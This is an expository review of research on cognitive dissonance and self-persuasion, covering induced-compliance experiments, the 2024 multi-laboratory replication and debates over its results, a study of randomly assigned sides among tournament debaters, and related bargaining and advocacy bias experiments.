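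Direct measurements of arousal have given less clear results. Croyle and Cooper repeated their alcohol experiment with electrodes on the students' fingers, counting brief spontaneous changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, a sign of arousal. High-choice men writing in favour of the ban averaged 8.1 of these changes, compared with 5.5 for low-choice men and 4.6 for high-choice men writing against the ban. But this time the high-choice writers didn't change their attitudes. Croyle and Cooper think the men blamed their arousal on the equipment, much as the students in 1974 blamed the pill. They had foreseen this possibility, so they had run the experiment without electrodes first. Even so, one set of students showed the attitude change and another showed the arousal, so the two experiments can't establish that the arousal caused the change.

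### Inferring an opinion from one's own behaviour

Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that discomfort isn't needed to explain the result. On his *self-perception* account, people often infer what they think as an onlooker would, from their behavior and its circumstances. Someone who praises a task for twenty dollars is probably doing it for the money, while someone who praises it for one dollar probably liked it. Bem described the Stanford experiment to people who had not taken part, and they judged that the man paid one dollar had enjoyed the tasks more than the man paid twenty. Their judgments matched the original pattern even though they had not told a lie or felt any tension about it.

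Bem's account also explains why choice matters, since an essay that people had to write is poor evidence of what they think. Its weakness is that a participant who has just spent an hour turning pegs can remember how it felt, which an onlooker can't. Bem has to assume that such memories are vague or that people don't consult them much. This is plausible for a bland task or an issue people have thought little about, but much less so for an opinion they have held firmly for years.

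Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, used this difference to work out where each theory applies. A person's *latitude of acceptance* is the range of positions she finds tolerable, and her *latitude of rejection* is the range she finds objectionable. A student who wants tuition frozen may find a 2% rise tolerable and a 20% rise outrageous. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper had students endorse a position in one range or the other, and gave some of them something external to blame for any tension they felt. When they had something else to blame, students who endorsed an objectionable position changed no more than low-choice students did, but those who endorsed a tolerable one still changed. Discomfort therefore seems to have been necessary for change after endorsing an objectionable position, but not after endorsing a tolerable one.

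David Ronis and Anthony Greenwald challenged this division in a comment on the paper. In reply, *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) defends it, arguing that neither theory alone can explain all the existing results. If the division is right, self-perception theory applies when the assigned position is close to the speaker's own, and dissonance theory applies when it is counter-attitudinal. The boundary depends on the person as well as the topic, so two students assigned the same essay could fall on different sides of it.

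### Unwanted consequences

In 1984 Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed that people feel dissonance when they hold themselves responsible for an unwanted result, and that inconsistency alone doesn't cause it. The man in the waiting room was inconsistent, but he also misled a stranger into expecting an enjoyable hour. Students who write in favour of an alcohol ban may help to bring one about. On this view, choice matters because people don't feel responsible for what they had to do.

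Calder, Ross and Insko (1973), in *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, had already found support for part of this. They ran a version of the Stanford experiment with 108 women, varying payment, choice and whether the lie had a bad consequence. Payment had an effect only when the lie had a bad consequence. In that case, less pay produced more attitude change when the women had a choice, and more pay produced more change when they didn't.

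In *Motivational Basis of Dissonance* (1989), Scher and Cooper ran a sharper test that separated harm from inconsistency. They had some people write essays that agreed with their own views but could still do harm, for example by putting readers off. Writers showed signs of dissonance whenever they felt responsible for an unwanted outcome, whichever side they had argued.

In 1996, Harmon-Jones, Brehm and colleagues did the opposite in *Evidence That the Production of Aversive Consequences Is Not Necessary*. They kept the inconsistency and removed the harm. Participants tasted a pleasant or an unpleasant drink and then, with high or low choice, wrote a sentence saying they liked it. They threw the paper away immediately afterwards, so the sentence could not mislead anyone. Participants with high choice still came to view the unpleasant drink more favourably. The 1984 proposal could accommodate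 this finding by counting the writing of a falsehood as an unwanted result, but every inconsistent statement would then have such a result, and the proposal would no longer differ from Festinger's original theory.

Both sets of results can be right if harm is sufficient but not necessary for dissonance. *Taking a Closer Look* offers one way to combine them. Using an idea that goes back to Elliot Aronson, it argues that people feel dissonance when they act against their picture of themselves, and that responsibility and harm matter because of what they imply about the self. Someone who thinks of herself as honest and kind could be upset both by telling a harmless lie and by writing a sincere essay that hurts somebody.

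### Concern about being judged

Rosenberg's explanation does not require the low-paid group to have changed their opinions more than the high-paid group did. He thought that people in experiments worry about how the psychologist will judge them, which he called *evaluation apprehension*. Twenty dollars for two minutes' work was a startling sum in 1959. A student might well have wondered whether the experimenter was testing if money could buy his opinion, and then insisted that the tasks were dull to show that it couldn't. The men paid twenty dollars would then have hidden a change of opinion that the men paid one dollar were willing to report.

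A control group doesn't rule this out, because it can't show what the twenty-dollar men were holding back. Separating the payment from the rating might rule it out. Festinger and Carlsmith had tried to separate them by using an interviewer from another project, but the experimenter walked each man to the interview. Rosenberg separated the two more thoroughly and got the opposite result, as his explanation predicted.

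The second experiment by Linder, Cooper and Jones weakens this argument. They kept Rosenberg's separation and varied how free the students were to refuse, and the small payment again produced more change. So fear of looking bribable can't account for the whole effect, though it may have contributed at Stanford. The wish to look consistent is harder to dismiss. Someone who has freely written in favour of an alcohol ban might report an opinion closer to the essay for that reason. Croyle and Cooper had students seal their answers in an envelope addressed to the committee, which should reduce the wish to impress the experimenter but not the wish to look consistent to the committee.

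### When there is no choice

The explanations overlap most in what they predict for people who merely follow an instruction.

| Explanation | Prediction without choice |
|---|---|
| Dissonance as discomfort | Little change, because the instruction justifies the act, unless something else makes the writer tense |
| Self-perception | Little change, because an essay written to order is poor evidence of its writer's opinion |
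| Unwanted consequences | Little change even if the essay does harm, because the writer doesn't feel responsible |
| Concern about being judged | More change with more pay, provided the writer sees no link between the payment and the rating |
| Incentives and biased scanning | Change even without choice, and more of it with more pay |

Three rival theories therefore predict that a low-choice group's attitudes won't change, so that result can't help anyone choose between them. In the two 1967 experiments, the poorly paid students who had no free choice differed little from the control group. Those paid 50 cents scored 1.66 in one experiment, compared with 1.71 for the control group, and 2.68 in the other, compared with 2.56.

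Students who were paid $2.50 and had no free choice averaged 2.34 and 3.46, well above the control groups both times. The incentive account predicts this result, unlike the first three explanations. But it doesn't obviously explain why extra pay had this effect only when the lie had a bad consequence, as Calder, Ross and Insko found.

Croyle and Cooper's low-choice writers moved 2.5 points towards the alcohol ban on the 31-point scale. Some of this may be self-persuasion despite little sense of choice, and some may be ordinary drift in ratings over a few weeks. The third group doesn't help separate the two, because those men wrote against the ban and moved 2.4 points in that direction.

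## The 39-laboratory replication of 2024

Croyle and Cooper couldn't separate the effect of writing the essay from ordinary drift in the ratings, because nobody in their experiment wrote about a different topic. Vaidis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories and added a group that did write about a different topic. They mainly wanted to test the effect of choice, which most dissonance researchers had treated as essential since the 1960s.

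### Why the older results looked doubtful

Croyle and Cooper tested ten men per condition and found a difference that converts to a *d* of 2.40. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, is 1.40 to 3.37. Vaidis and colleagues compare this with two meta-analyses, which pool many induced-compliance experiments. Kenworthy and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.81 in 2011, and Kim and colleagues found an average of about 0.51 in 2014.

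The figure of 2.40 compares the high-choice men with the other two groups combined. The gap was a little under 5 points on a 31-point scale, which is large but not enormous. A *d* of 2.40 therefore implies that the individual changes had a standard deviation of only about 2 points, so the men within each group changed by very similar amounts. In the 2024 study, the changes had a standard deviation of about 1.8 on a scale with only nine points. The ten high-choice men of 1983 may have been unusually alike by chance.

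Small experiments also distort a literature as a whole. With ten people per group, only a very large difference is statistically significant, so if journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects will be too large on average. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, surveyed about a hundred experiments that varied choice and had people write counter-attitudinal essays. The median experiment had 13.5 people per condition, and the largest had 70. An experiment needs 86 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.43, a typical value in social psychology. With 13 or 14, the chance is roughly 20%. If the true effect is that size, most of these experiments should have failed to detect it, so Sleegers and colleagues suspect that researchers left many failures unpublished.

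### The design

A journal accepted the design, planned sample size and main analyses before anyone collected data, so the researchers couldn't choose their main analyses after seeing the results. The laboratories, in 19 countries, recruited 4,898 students and ran the study in 14 languages. Most laboratories used higher tuition fees as the topic. Two chose other unpopular policies. Students in Bergen wrote in favour of harder exams, and students in Tehran wrote in favour of classes at six in the morning.

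In 37 laboratories, students rated the policy at least a week before the main session, usually in an online survey that also covered other student topics. Unlike Croyle and Cooper, Vaidis and colleagues accepted students regardless of their opinion, but the average first rating was about 1.6 on the nine-point scale, so most were strongly opposed.

In the main session, each student first did an unrelated task and then read that a university committee was considering the policy. The computer assigned one of three tasks:

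- High-choice writers argued for the policy after agreeing aloud to do so, with a reminder and a form worded almost as in 1983.
- Low-choice writers argued for the policy on instruction.
- Neutral writers had the same reminder and form as the high-choice writers but suggested other topics for future committees to look into.

Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, then immediately rated the policy again. The experimenter had to know who had been given a choice, but didn't know whether a student with a choice was writing for the policy or about other topics. Experimenters therefore had little chance to bias the comparison between these two groups of students with a choice.

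The main analysis also included students who refused to write or who argued against the policy. Earlier experiments usually dropped such people, who could make up around 20% of a condition. Dropping them probably leaves a more persuadable group, as it may have done in Festinger and Carlsmith's one-dollar condition.

The researchers excluded people for other reasons, under rules they had set in advance. About 900 students had guessed the purpose of the study, or weren't going to be at the same university the following year and so had less reason to care about its fees. About 110 had their session disturbed. They also dropped one laboratory, in Oman, where over half the students refused the task or had a disturbed session. The main analysis covered 3,822 students, and 2,724 of them had rated the policy both before and after.

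### The results

The reminder affected how free students felt to decline (*d* = 0.77 between high-choice and low-choice writers) but had almost no effect on their opinion of the policy.

| Average on a scale from 1 to 9 | High choice, for the policy | Low choice, for the policy | High choice, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Rating of the policy before writing | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
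| Rating of the policy after writing | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in rating | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

After writing, the high-choice group was very slightly less favourable to the policy than the low-choice group (*d* = −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.04), the reverse of the prediction. The high-choice group had moved 0.03 points further from its first rating than the low-choice group (*d* = 0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.11). Neither difference was statistically significant. Both intervals are far below 0.51, the lower of the two meta-analytic averages, so if choice has any effect under these conditions, it is tiny.

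After arguing for the policy, high-choice writers rated it more favourably than neutral writers did (*d* = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34), and their attitudes changed more (*d* = 0.31, interval 0.22 to 0.41). These effects are small by the usual conventions. A randomly chosen student who had argued for the policy would rate it higher than a randomly chosen neutral writer about 57% of the time. Students who had argued for the policy were still strongly against it on average.

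The neutral writers' ratings rose by 0.47 points although they had written nothing in favour of the policy. Some may have taken the news that a committee was considering it as a sign that there were good reasons for it. Others may have answered differently in a laboratory than they had at home. Whatever the cause, only about half of the one-point rise among the high-choice writers can be credited to their essays. The low-choice writers' ratings rose by 0.50 points more than the neutral group's, which was almost the same gain as the high-choice writers'. Something similar could be true of Croyle and Cooper's low-choice men.

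Vaidis and colleagues checked whether their own decisions had produced these results. They removed everyone who had refused or ignored the instructions, which was 11% of the high-choice writers and 6% of the low-choice writers. The high-choice average rose from 2.60 to 2.66, and the low-choice average fell from 2.66 to 2.63. This traditional practice therefore shifted the comparison towards the dissonance prediction, but by far too little to matter. Replacing the single question with an average of four didn't change the pattern either. They also found no sign that rating the policy beforehand had altered the effect of the essay, which somewhat eases Orne's worry that people who are tested twice will infer what they are supposed to do.

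### Did the low-choice group feel too free?

The most serious objection is that the low-choice writers may have felt they had a choice. In a commentary, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that these students rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. If they felt moderately free, they may also have felt dissonance and changed their attitudes for the same reason as the high-choice writers. The experiment would then have compared two groups that both felt they had a choice, and similar results would be expected.

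A comparison with Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment gives this objection some support. Their low-choice men rated their freedom about a third of the way up the scale, while the low-choice writers in 2024 rated theirs a little over two-fifths of the way up. The high-choice groups were about two-thirds of the way up in both experiments, so the instructions separated the groups less well in 2024. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) suggests that an instruction to begin may no longer feel like an order, because students now sign consent forms that stress their right to withdraw and click "accept" on browser cookies every day.

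Sleegers and colleagues looked at 61 studies that had reported how free people felt, and confirmed that their own low-choice writers had felt freer than usual. But in nine of those studies, low-choice participants had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. A defender of the theory who accepts those nine studies can't easily reject the replication on the grounds that its low-choice group felt too free. The nine studies don't establish much beyond that, because Sleegers and colleagues think much of this literature may consist of false positives, and a false positive isn't evidence that choice has an effect even when the low-choice group feels free.

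The objection also depends on how much freedom is enough, and dissonance researchers have never agreed on that. Some think attitude change grows steadily with the feeling of choice. If so, a two-point gap in felt freedom should have produced some gap in attitudes, and with samples this large the researchers would probably have detected even a modest one. Others think people need to feel only a minimum of freedom. But low-choice writers' answers varied widely (standard deviation 2.78), so many of them must have felt much less free than the average of 4.44. Unless the minimum is very low, more low-choice than high-choice writers should have fallen below it, and the two groups' average attitudes should still have differed. An experiment with three or four levels of choice could test these possibilities better than one with two.

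Pauer, Linne and Erb also reanalysed the data, comparing students by how free they said they had felt rather than by what the experimenter had told them. Among those who had argued for the policy, students who reported high freedom moved towards it, and those who reported low freedom didn't. Pauer and colleagues take this as evidence that feeling free matters, even though the experimenter's instructions made no difference to attitudes.

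This finding is correlational, as Sleegers and colleagues replied, and Pauer, Linne and Erb had not registered the analysis beforehand. A student who hates the idea of higher fees may resent having to argue for them, and so report little freedom, and may also refuse to change her mind. The strength of her opinion would explain both, even if her sense of freedom had no effect on her attitude. People who generally feel in control of their lives might also report more freedom and be more relaxed about revising an opinion. Among neutral writers, those who had felt freer became less favourable to the policy, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

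The change in attitude could also have caused the feeling of freedom, since students rated the policy before they rated their freedom. A student who had just become slightly more favorable to higher fees might have looked back on the essay as something she had been happy to write. Random assignment avoids these problems because it raised felt freedom in one group regardless of what anyone thought of the policy. If felt freedom caused attitude change, attitudes in that group should have risen as well. They didn't, which is better evidence about cause than the correlation is.

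### Other objections and later work

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones proposed several more reasons for the failure. Students might have blamed their unease on the pandemic, much as Zanna and Cooper's students blamed it on a pill. One training video showed an experimenter who seemed nervous. The essays might have been too long, and the unrelated task at the start might have made the issue feel less important.

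Sleegers and colleagues answered all of these objections. Most laboratories began collecting data after students had been living with masks and distancing for almost a year. One nervous experimenter can't explain a result from dozens of laboratories. Croyle and Cooper had asked for several forceful arguments too. If a short task beforehand eliminates dissonance, people should hardly ever feel it outside a laboratory, because they have almost always just been doing something else.

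Their weakest reply is that if the pandemic had given students something else to blame for their unease, the difference between the counter-attitudinal and neutral essays should have disappeared too. This follows only if unease caused that difference. If students changed their minds because of the arguments they had thought of, the pandemic could have removed the effect of choice without removing the effect of writing.

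In another commentary, Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann addressed such defences in general, pointing out that when a large replication fails, results usually vary little from site to site, and researchers with longer publication records are no more likely to reproduce the effect. The 2024 data fit this pattern. Vaidis and colleagues found no statistically significant variation in the effects between laboratories, although several of the teams had produced the classic result before.

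Averages could still hide differences between people. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a registered plan to reanalyse the same data and test whether the effect is stronger in people who see themselves as independent of others, and in more individualistic countries. This is plausible, because people who think their actions express who they are have more reason to be bothered by writing an essay they didn't believe. But the effect did not clearly vary between laboratories in countries as different as the United States and Japan, which makes a large cultural effect on this outcome less likely.

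The preprint *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reports evidence from outside the laboratory that military conscripts don't come to justify their service as induced compliance would predict, that hazing in student fraternities doesn't increase group solidarity, and that cults tend not to survive failed prophecies. These findings are a reason to doubt some famous applications of dissonance theory, but they have little bearing on the essay experiments. Conscripts have no choice about serving, so a theory that makes choice essential doesn't predict that their attitudes will change. Also, none of the people in these cases had to make a case for a view they rejected.

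*Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, including Vaidis, concludes that the replication does not invalidate the theory as a whole. It recommends methods that don't rely on choice, such as *induced hypocrisy*, where people publicly recommend something and then recall times they failed to do it themselves. That may be a good way to study dissonance, but it wouldn't help explain self-persuasion, because participants usually argue for something they already believe.

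### What might have moved the ratings

In the replication, arguing for the policy shifted attitudes by about half a point, whether or not participants were reminded that they had a choice. Sleegers sees this as support for Festinger's original idea that inconsistency itself is what matters. He says in an account by the Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that the result "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory.

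Students' reported feelings partly fit this view. On five-point scales, high-choice writers said they had felt more uncomfortable than neutral writers (2.13 against 1.87) and considerably more conflicted (2.61 against 1.89). Low-choice writers gave almost the same answers as high-choice writers, so arguing for higher fees made students uneasy even when they were told to do it.

It is less clear that the unease changed anyone's mind. Among the high-choice writers, those who reported more discomfort or conflict were less favourable to the policy afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort pushes people towards the position they have argued. Students who disliked the policy most may have found the essay most unpleasant and also been hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues warn against reading too much into this correlation, since the study wasn't designed to measure feelings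 and students reported them only after rating the policy. By then, someone who had reduced her discomfort by changing her mind might remember less of it.

Vaidis and colleagues also argue that the discomfort is evidence against Bem's self-perception theory, which doesn't involve any. But a student could feel uneasy while writing and still infer her opinion from what she wrote. The lack of an effect of choice is better evidence against the theory, which predicts less attitude change in the low-choice group.

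This result is consistent with biased scanning, since a student can search for reasons to raise fees whether or not anyone told her she could refuse. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this explanation. They had raters score how persuasive the arguments were, so one could test whether students who wrote better arguments changed their attitudes more, but they did not report that analysis. They have released a third of the data for exploration and plan to release the rest within four years of publication, so that other researchers can register a prediction before testing it on new cases.

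Some of the half-point difference may also come from cues about the expected answer, which the neutral task didn't contain. Excluding students who guessed the study's purpose reduces this problem, but others may have followed the cues without noticing them.

The experiment had no group that read other students' arguments without writing any, so it can't show that the students' own effort mattered. Such a group would have helped to separate the effect of making a case from that of merely considering one, as Janis and King tried to do in 1954. The experiment also can't show how long the change lasted, because students gave their second rating as soon as they finished writing.

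## What a randomly assigned side does to tournament debaters

The students in the 2024 replication rated the policy as soon as they finished a five-minute essay, and they faced no penalty for insincere answers. Debating tournaments allow a harder test of self-persuasion, because debaters care about winning, have years of practice, and argue whichever side the organisers give them.

Outside a tournament, it is hard to tell whether arguing for a view makes people believe it. A politician may campaign for lower taxes because he already wanted them. Tournament organisers assign sides at random, so if debaters on the two sides of a motion later differ in their views, the assignment caused the difference. Each round is therefore a natural experiment, and researchers only have to add the measurements. The assignment is also public, so debaters, unlike the tuition students, have no reason to take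 it as a hint that their side is right.

### Three measures of a debater's view

In *Self-Persuasion*, the economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. Two took place in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019, and the other two, the Amsterdam Open and the London School of Economics Open, online during the pandemic. In each round, two teams of two argued for a motion and two teams argued against it. The teams had 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed, and then debated for about an hour.

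Debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, before they knew any motions. In each round they answered more questions just before the first speech, and again after the debate but before the judges announced the result. The questions covered three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, where the truth of the statement would help one side. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one statement was that over 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.
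- **Confidence.** Debaters gave the probability that teams arguing for the motion would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms. Leaving out their own room made this a question about the strength of the case rather than their own skill.
- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side of the motion, such as a group campaigning for freedom of movement. The researchers then paid out one of these choices, picked at random.

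For the first two measures, debaters could win a cash prize, and their chance of winning depended on their accuracy:

$$\text{chance of winning} = 1 - \left(R - \frac{r}{100}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the probability the debater reported, from 0 to 100, and *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. A debater who thinks a statement is 63% likely to be true does best by answering 63, which gives her a 76.7% chance of the prize by her own estimate. If she answers 89, the chance falls to 69.9%.

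### The gap between the two sides

At the start, debaters who would argue for a motion and those who would argue against it held almost identical factual beliefs, averaging 50.2 and 50.1 on a scale where higher numbers favour the motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups' beliefs differed.

| Gap between supporters and opponents | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
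| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the case for the motion (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 (online tournaments only) |
| Donations (nine steps) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

All of these gaps were statistically significant except the one in donations before the debate. Before the debate, the gaps were 0.26 standard deviations for factual beliefs, 0.23 for confidence and 0.05 for donations. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the average of the three is about a fifth of the average effect in comparable laboratory studies. They suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked topics that divide people, and that journals may have favoured large effects.

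The 0.26 for factual beliefs is the gap between debaters who had prepared opposite cases, so if both sides moved equally, each moved only about 0.13 standard deviations. The 2024 replication found the same figure for writing in favor of the policy, but it compared those writers with people who had written about something else. The adjudicators at the online tournaments provide a rough check on whether both sides moved equally, because they knew the motions but had no side. Their factual beliefs averaged 54.6, compared with 60.5 for supporters and 51.5 for opponents. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that both sides moved by similar amounts, although the adjudicators were somewhat closer to the opponents.

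The evidence on donations is weaker. The 2019 working paper version of *Self-Persuasion*, which covered only the first two tournaments, reported that debaters became more willing to give to causes on their side. The gap before the debate was 0.28 of a step at those tournaments but −0.02 at the online ones. The researchers blame the survey, because the donation question was the last and most complicated, and online debaters answered it under time pressure with little supervision. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. A debater can also come to think that a statistic supporting their side is probably true without caring more about the cause.

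The effect also varied widely between motions. The gap in factual beliefs was 0.83 standard deviations for a motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. For a motion on seizing empty homes during housing shortages, it was −0.28, meaning debaters leaned slightly against their assigned side. Motions with large gaps in factual beliefs didn't reliably have large gaps in confidence. An experiment that used only one motion, or one kind of question, could therefore have produced a very different estimate of the effect.

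### Hearing the other side

After an hour of debate, all the debaters in a room had heard the same speeches. If they had weighed the arguments evenly, their views should have moved closer together. The gap in factual beliefs shrank by about two points, which could easily be chance. Only online debaters answered the confidence question after the debate, and their gap grew from 6.9 to 7.9, which could also be chance. The gap among all debaters was 5.9 beforehand, so comparing that figure with 7.9 would overstate the increase.

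If the debate had halved the gap in factual beliefs, the study would have had a 79% chance of detecting the change. It would probably have detected a larger reduction, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

Debaters had listened to each other, since the average number of arguments they could give for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 in the online debates. The debates also seem to have reduced political disagreement. Beforehand, debaters whose politics matched a motion gave factual answers 4.6 points more favourable to it than other debaters did. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this gap shrank because debaters spent the whole hour defending their assigned side, which for many meant arguing against their own politics.

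### Are debaters only staying in role?

A debater about to speak for a motion might write that its best statistic is probably true while privately believing otherwise. The prizes for accuracy should discourage this, and at the online tournaments the researchers offered €5 for some answers and €50 for others. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

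This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because the scoring rule barely penalizes small exaggerations. If a debater's answer differs from her real belief by 4 points, her chance of winning falls by 0.04², or 0.16 percentage points. With a €50 prize, that costs her 8 cents, and only if the researchers draw that question for payment. An exaggeration of 40 points would cost €8. The prizes could therefore deter a few debaters from large exaggerations, but they gave everyone else little reason to avoid small ones. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out that the larger prize cut the gap in factual beliefs by more than half.

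*Self-Persuasion* gives a higher estimate of what the bias cost, about €2 of a €50 prize, based on how much more often the adjudicators' answers would have won. But adjudicators are experienced debaters who may know more facts, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

The answers from the second day are better evidence. At the end of the qualifying rounds, online debaters answered the same factual questions as before the tournament. Answers still differed by 4.1 points between the two sides, about 80% of the gap just after the debates. Excluding the final round, which took place on the second day, barely changed the result. By then the debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion and had no reason to stay in role for the earlier ones. Anyone who wanted to look consistent would have repeated her answer from before the tournament, which would have narrowed the gap.

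Debaters might still have been trying to help the researchers. When asked at the end what they thought the study was about, 19% of those who answered guessed something close to the main hypothesis. Excluding them hardly changed the gaps measured before the debate, which were then 6.9 points for factual beliefs and 5.7 for confidence. Some of the others may have guessed and not said so, as Orne would have pointed out. But debaters expect to be given a side, so the assignment itself was less of a clue than it would be in a laboratory.

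It is less clear that producing arguments caused the change. The organisers randomised which side people argued, but everyone had prepared a case before the first survey in each round, so the design can't separate two explanations. A debater might believe a convenient fact because she has just built a case around it, or because she wants to win and hopes it is true.

The researchers asked debaters how many arguments they had thought of for each side. On average, debaters had almost one more for their own side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. The analysis makes the strong assumption that nothing else led some debaters both to think of more arguments for a side and to believe in it more. Among debaters on the same side, those with a more lopsided set of arguments had only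 very slightly more lopsided beliefs (a correlation of 0.06). These results modestly support biased scanning as an explanation of the effect on confidence, but offer little support for it as an explanation of the effect on factual beliefs.

### Believing something in order to persuade others

People may argue a case better if they believe it. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Someone who knows she is lying may look nervous, and has to keep track of both the truth and the lie. If she believes what she says, she has neither problem, and others may punish her less if it turns out to be false. She may also seem more confident, which is useful even when she isn't deceiving anyone.

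On this strategic account, people should start to believe their case before they have to persuade anyone, because that is when the belief is useful. They should believe it more when persuading others brings larger rewards and less when mistakes have worse consequences. In a rival account by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, self-persuasion is a by-product. They argue that human reasoning developed to find arguments that convince others, so it mostly finds arguments for one's own side. People then persuade themselves because they don't allow for how one-sided their search was.

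At the tournament, the gap had appeared before the first speech, as the strategic account predicts. The by-product account also predicts this, because debaters had already spent 15 minutes looking for arguments. Greenwald's students likewise shifted towards a side they only expected to defend. The gap lasted until the second day, which is slightly harder for the strategic account to explain, since a belief about an old motion no longer helps anyone to win. A defender of that account could reply that people can't simply drop a belief once it stops being useful.

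The results on incentives are also inconclusive. Under the strategic account, making mistakes more expensive should reduce the bias, but the tenfold increase in the prize had no clear effect. However, small errors cost only a few cents even with the larger prize, so debaters may have had no reason to give up a belief that might help them win. The tournaments also didn't vary the reward for persuading.

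The blog post *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele. People took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. These people became about 6 percentage points more confident about their scores, even though they were betting money on their real performance. The researchers also raised some people's confidence separately and found that this made them more persuasive. This supports the strategic account more directly than the tournaments do, but the claims were about the speakers' own abilities, and people have other reasons to think well of themselves that don't apply to, say, a motion on geoengineering.

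If the strategic account is right, debaters who believe their side should also do better. Judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side, but the relationship was not statistically significant by the usual standard. It held for beliefs measured before the tournament, so debaters changing their minds during preparation can't fully explain it. Debaters who already believe a statistic that helps their side may just know more about the topic.

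Among debaters with more years of practice than the median, the gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points, compared with about 10 among the rest, but the gap in confidence was roughly the same in both groups. The strategic account might explain this if sounding sure matters more to a speech than being wrong about a statistic. But the researchers didn't assign experience at random, and experienced debaters may be harder to mislead about facts because they know more of them. Experienced people also seem to be aware of the bias. The adjudicators predicted a gap of 10.5 points in the online debaters' factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8.

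### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

Debaters always know their side before they hear the other team's case. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and three colleagues varied when people learned their side. They had 94 people negotiate in pairs over a lawsuit about a collision between a motorcycle and a car, with one person representing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same case materials, said what settlement would be fair, and predicted what a judge would award. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the materials, and others learned them afterwards.

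In an earlier mock-trial experiment by the same four researchers, with 160 people, those representing the plaintiff thought a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher than those representing the defendant did, and predicted that the judge would award about $14,500 more, according to *Self-Persuasion*. In the 1995 experiment, pairs who knew their roles while reading disagreed more, and failed to settle more often, than pairs who learned their roles afterwards, even though both groups had the same materials and a side to argue. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. For example, the plaintiff's representative might notice the driver's mistakes and skim past the motorcyclist's. Someone who learns her role afterwards has already read about both.

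Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when people knew their role before studying the case, but the effect was much smaller than in the original.

This result may help explain why the tournament debates didn't close the gap between the sides. A debater hears her opponents' arguments when she already has a case to defend, and that order produced more bias in the negotiations. The result is also consistent with Greenwald's later finding that being assigned a side has little effect on how people judge arguments they have already read.

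*The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) found bias even when people knew the truth before they got a role. In the first experiment, participants read about Harrison, a finance executive on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. Some read that he had stolen the money, and others that he had given it to a children's hospital and that hackers had altered the records. The researchers then assigned each person to prosecute or defend him, with $10 bonuses for the five best performers in each role. The trial was a game in which defenders pressed the space bar to remove the word "GUILTY" from under his photograph, and prosecutors did the same with "INNOCENT".

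Across ten experiments with 3,104 people, having an incentive to advocate for or against someone changed what people believed about that person's character, guilt and deserved punishment. Melnikoff and Strohminger call this bias automatic, meaning that people can't prevent it by trying. It appeared in their third experiment even though they warned people that the role might bias them and told them they had to judge Harrison accurately to succeed. It also appeared when they paid people for true beliefs, and among professional lawyers, whose training is supposed to protect them from it.

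These experiments are consistent with the 1995 result about order. Harrison's story made the facts of the case plain from the start, so people had little room to read them selectively. But they also judged his character from anecdotes, such as one about returning extra change to a cashier and one about stealing a bike. They seem to have read these after learning their role, at least in the fourth experiment. Someone who knows that Harrison is innocent can still decide that the bike theft reveals what he is really like. The first experiment also didn't vary whether people learned their role before or after reading the story, so it can't show whether learning it first would have increased the bias.

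The space-bar game required no arguments. The fourth experiment compared prosecutors who expected to play the game at the end with people who learned the same rules but knew they would never play. This separates knowing what a prosecutor does from intending to do it. If taking on the role is enough to change people's judgements, some of the gap among tournament debaters may also come from having a side to win for, and that part would have appeared even if they had spent the 15 minutes doing something else.

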